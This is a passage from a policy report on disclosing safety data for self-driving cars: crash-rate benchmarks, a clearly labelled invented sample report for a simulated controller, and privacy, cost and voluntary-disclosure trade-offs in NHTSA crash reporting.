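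The two at-fault injury crashes give a rate of 0.2 per million miles, with an interval from 0.02 to 0.72. This fleet has no comparable human rate, because the police records don't apply the same fault rule. The newer software has a slightly higher injury rate than the older version (1.3 against 1.1 per million miles), but chance easily explains the difference. Publishing both counts would still let readers add later months and see whether the gap persists.

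A company could add a stricter benchmark alongside the average driver. Waymo's researchers cite a study by N. J. Goodall that approximates the crash rate of a sober, rested, attentive and cautious driver. Goodall adjusted the overall crash rate using estimates of how much drink, tiredness and distraction raise the risk. The result is too rough to be the main comparison, but it partly answers the complaint that the average includes drunk drivers.

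### A model report for a simulated controller

A simulation report needs more detail about the test, because the researchers choose the traffic, the scenes and what happens after a crash. These entries are also invented.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Question | Does the new controller have fewer at-fault collisions than the previous one in replayed city traffic? |
| Controller | Version 2.3, trained five times with different random seeds |
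| Test | Closed loop with log replay, simulator version 1.4 |
| Exposure | 10,000 runs of up to 20 seconds, about 55 hours and 1,600 km. Each of the five copies drives 2,000 different scenes. |
| Event | The car's exact outline overlaps another road user's. The run ends at first contact. |
| Fault rule | NAVSIM's rule, chosen before the test |
| Benchmark | Version 2.2, also trained five times, on the same scenes with the same settings |
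| Scoring check | The recorded human paths produce 3 false collisions in 10,000 scenes. |
| Exclusions | The researchers replaced 40 scenes that began with vehicles already overlapping, before testing either version. |
| Other failures | Version 2.3 left the road in 85 runs and version 2.2 in 60. |

The severity classes use the higher Delta-V of the two vehicles. Pedestrians and cyclists have their own row because Delta-V predicts their injuries poorly. An attached file would list the impact speed of each collision.

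| Severity class | All collisions, version 2.3 | At fault, version 2.3 (95% interval) | At fault, version 2.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle, below 1 mph | 58 | 10 (5 to 18) | 12 |
| Vehicle, 1 to 5 mph | 126 | 36 (25 to 50) | 50 |
| Vehicle, 5 to 15 mph | 92 | 42 (30 to 57) | 76 |
| Vehicle, above 15 mph | 14 | 6 (2 to 13) | 14 |
| Pedestrian or cyclist | 10 | 6 (2 to 13) | 8 |
| Total | 300 (233 to 367) | 100 (72 to 128) | 160 (125 to 195) |

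The intervals for the totals come from the spread between the five copies. The intervals for single classes are simpler Poisson intervals and may be too narrow.

The new version has 38% fewer at-fault collisions. The two intervals overlap slightly, between 125 and 128, but chance alone would seldom produce a gap this large. Above 15 mph, the drop is proportionally larger, with 6 collisions against 14, but the evidence is weaker because two equally good controllers would differ by at least that much about one time in nine. The new version also leaves the road more often, which a report limited to collisions would not show. These tables do not compare the controller with human drivers or predict a crash rate on real roads.

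### Privacy, trade secrets and cost

Detailed location records could reveal where passengers live and work. Waymo's researchers therefore recommend publishing totals instead of individual trips, and the company gives its mileage by map cell. A month's mileage in a cell with few trips could still come from one household, but a company can merge such cells or report them quarterly. Monthly mileage for a whole city reveals almost nothing about any passenger, so privacy is a good reason to withhold trip records but not mileage.

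Companies have a stronger case for protecting details of their software, but two of the fields they can withhold, the software version and the written account of the crash, are among the most useful for judging safety. Analysts can't tell an old release from a new one if the version is withheld. The Institute's reviewers needed the account to judge whether a person would have reported the crash, but nearly all the accounts they reviewed had something removed, and a few were blank.

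A company could protect its methods by labelling releases "version 17" and "version 18", which shows when the software changed but not how. Standard codes for damage and crash type would also reduce the need for written accounts. An intermediary like MITRE can hold more sensitive data, but if it hides the companies' names, passengers and regulators can't use the results to compare services.

It is hard to justify keeping mileage secret, because Waymo has published detailed figures since late 2024 and continued to expand. A smaller company may have more to lose, because its mileage would show investors how slowly it is growing, but that commercial harm has to be weighed against the interest of everyone who shares the road with the cars.

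The administrative burden looks modest. NHTSA estimates that a crash report takes two hours and that complying with the whole order takes 19,208 hours a year, down from 31,319 under the earlier rules. That averages about 175 hours for each of the 110 companies. The Texas transport department and the Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers, questioned the agency's estimates, but NHTSA kept them. If each of the 67 companies reporting ADS crashes spent two hours a month reporting mileage, the total would rise by about 1,600 hours, or 8%. Two hours is a guess, and setting up the system would take longer, but these companies already track their cars closely. Level 2 systems would be harder to cover because most of those cars belong to private owners and some send little data back.

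### The limits of voluntary disclosure

When disclosure is voluntary, companies with good results have more reason to publish than companies with bad ones. The public record then makes the industry look safer than it is, even if every published number is correct. Waymo's results may be typical of driverless cars or far better than the rest, and readers can't tell which from Waymo's data alone. A company can also stop publishing when its results get worse, or change its definitions so that the old and new figures can't be compared.

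Published figures also need checking. Some commenters asked NHTSA to require independent verification of crash reports. The agency declined, saying this would delay the reports and add to their cost, and that it already compares the reports with police reports, news coverage and complaints. Those sources can reveal a missing crash but not an inflated mileage total. An auditor could compare a sample of odometer readings with the company's records once a year. This wouldn't delay crash reports or require the company to publish data on individual trips.
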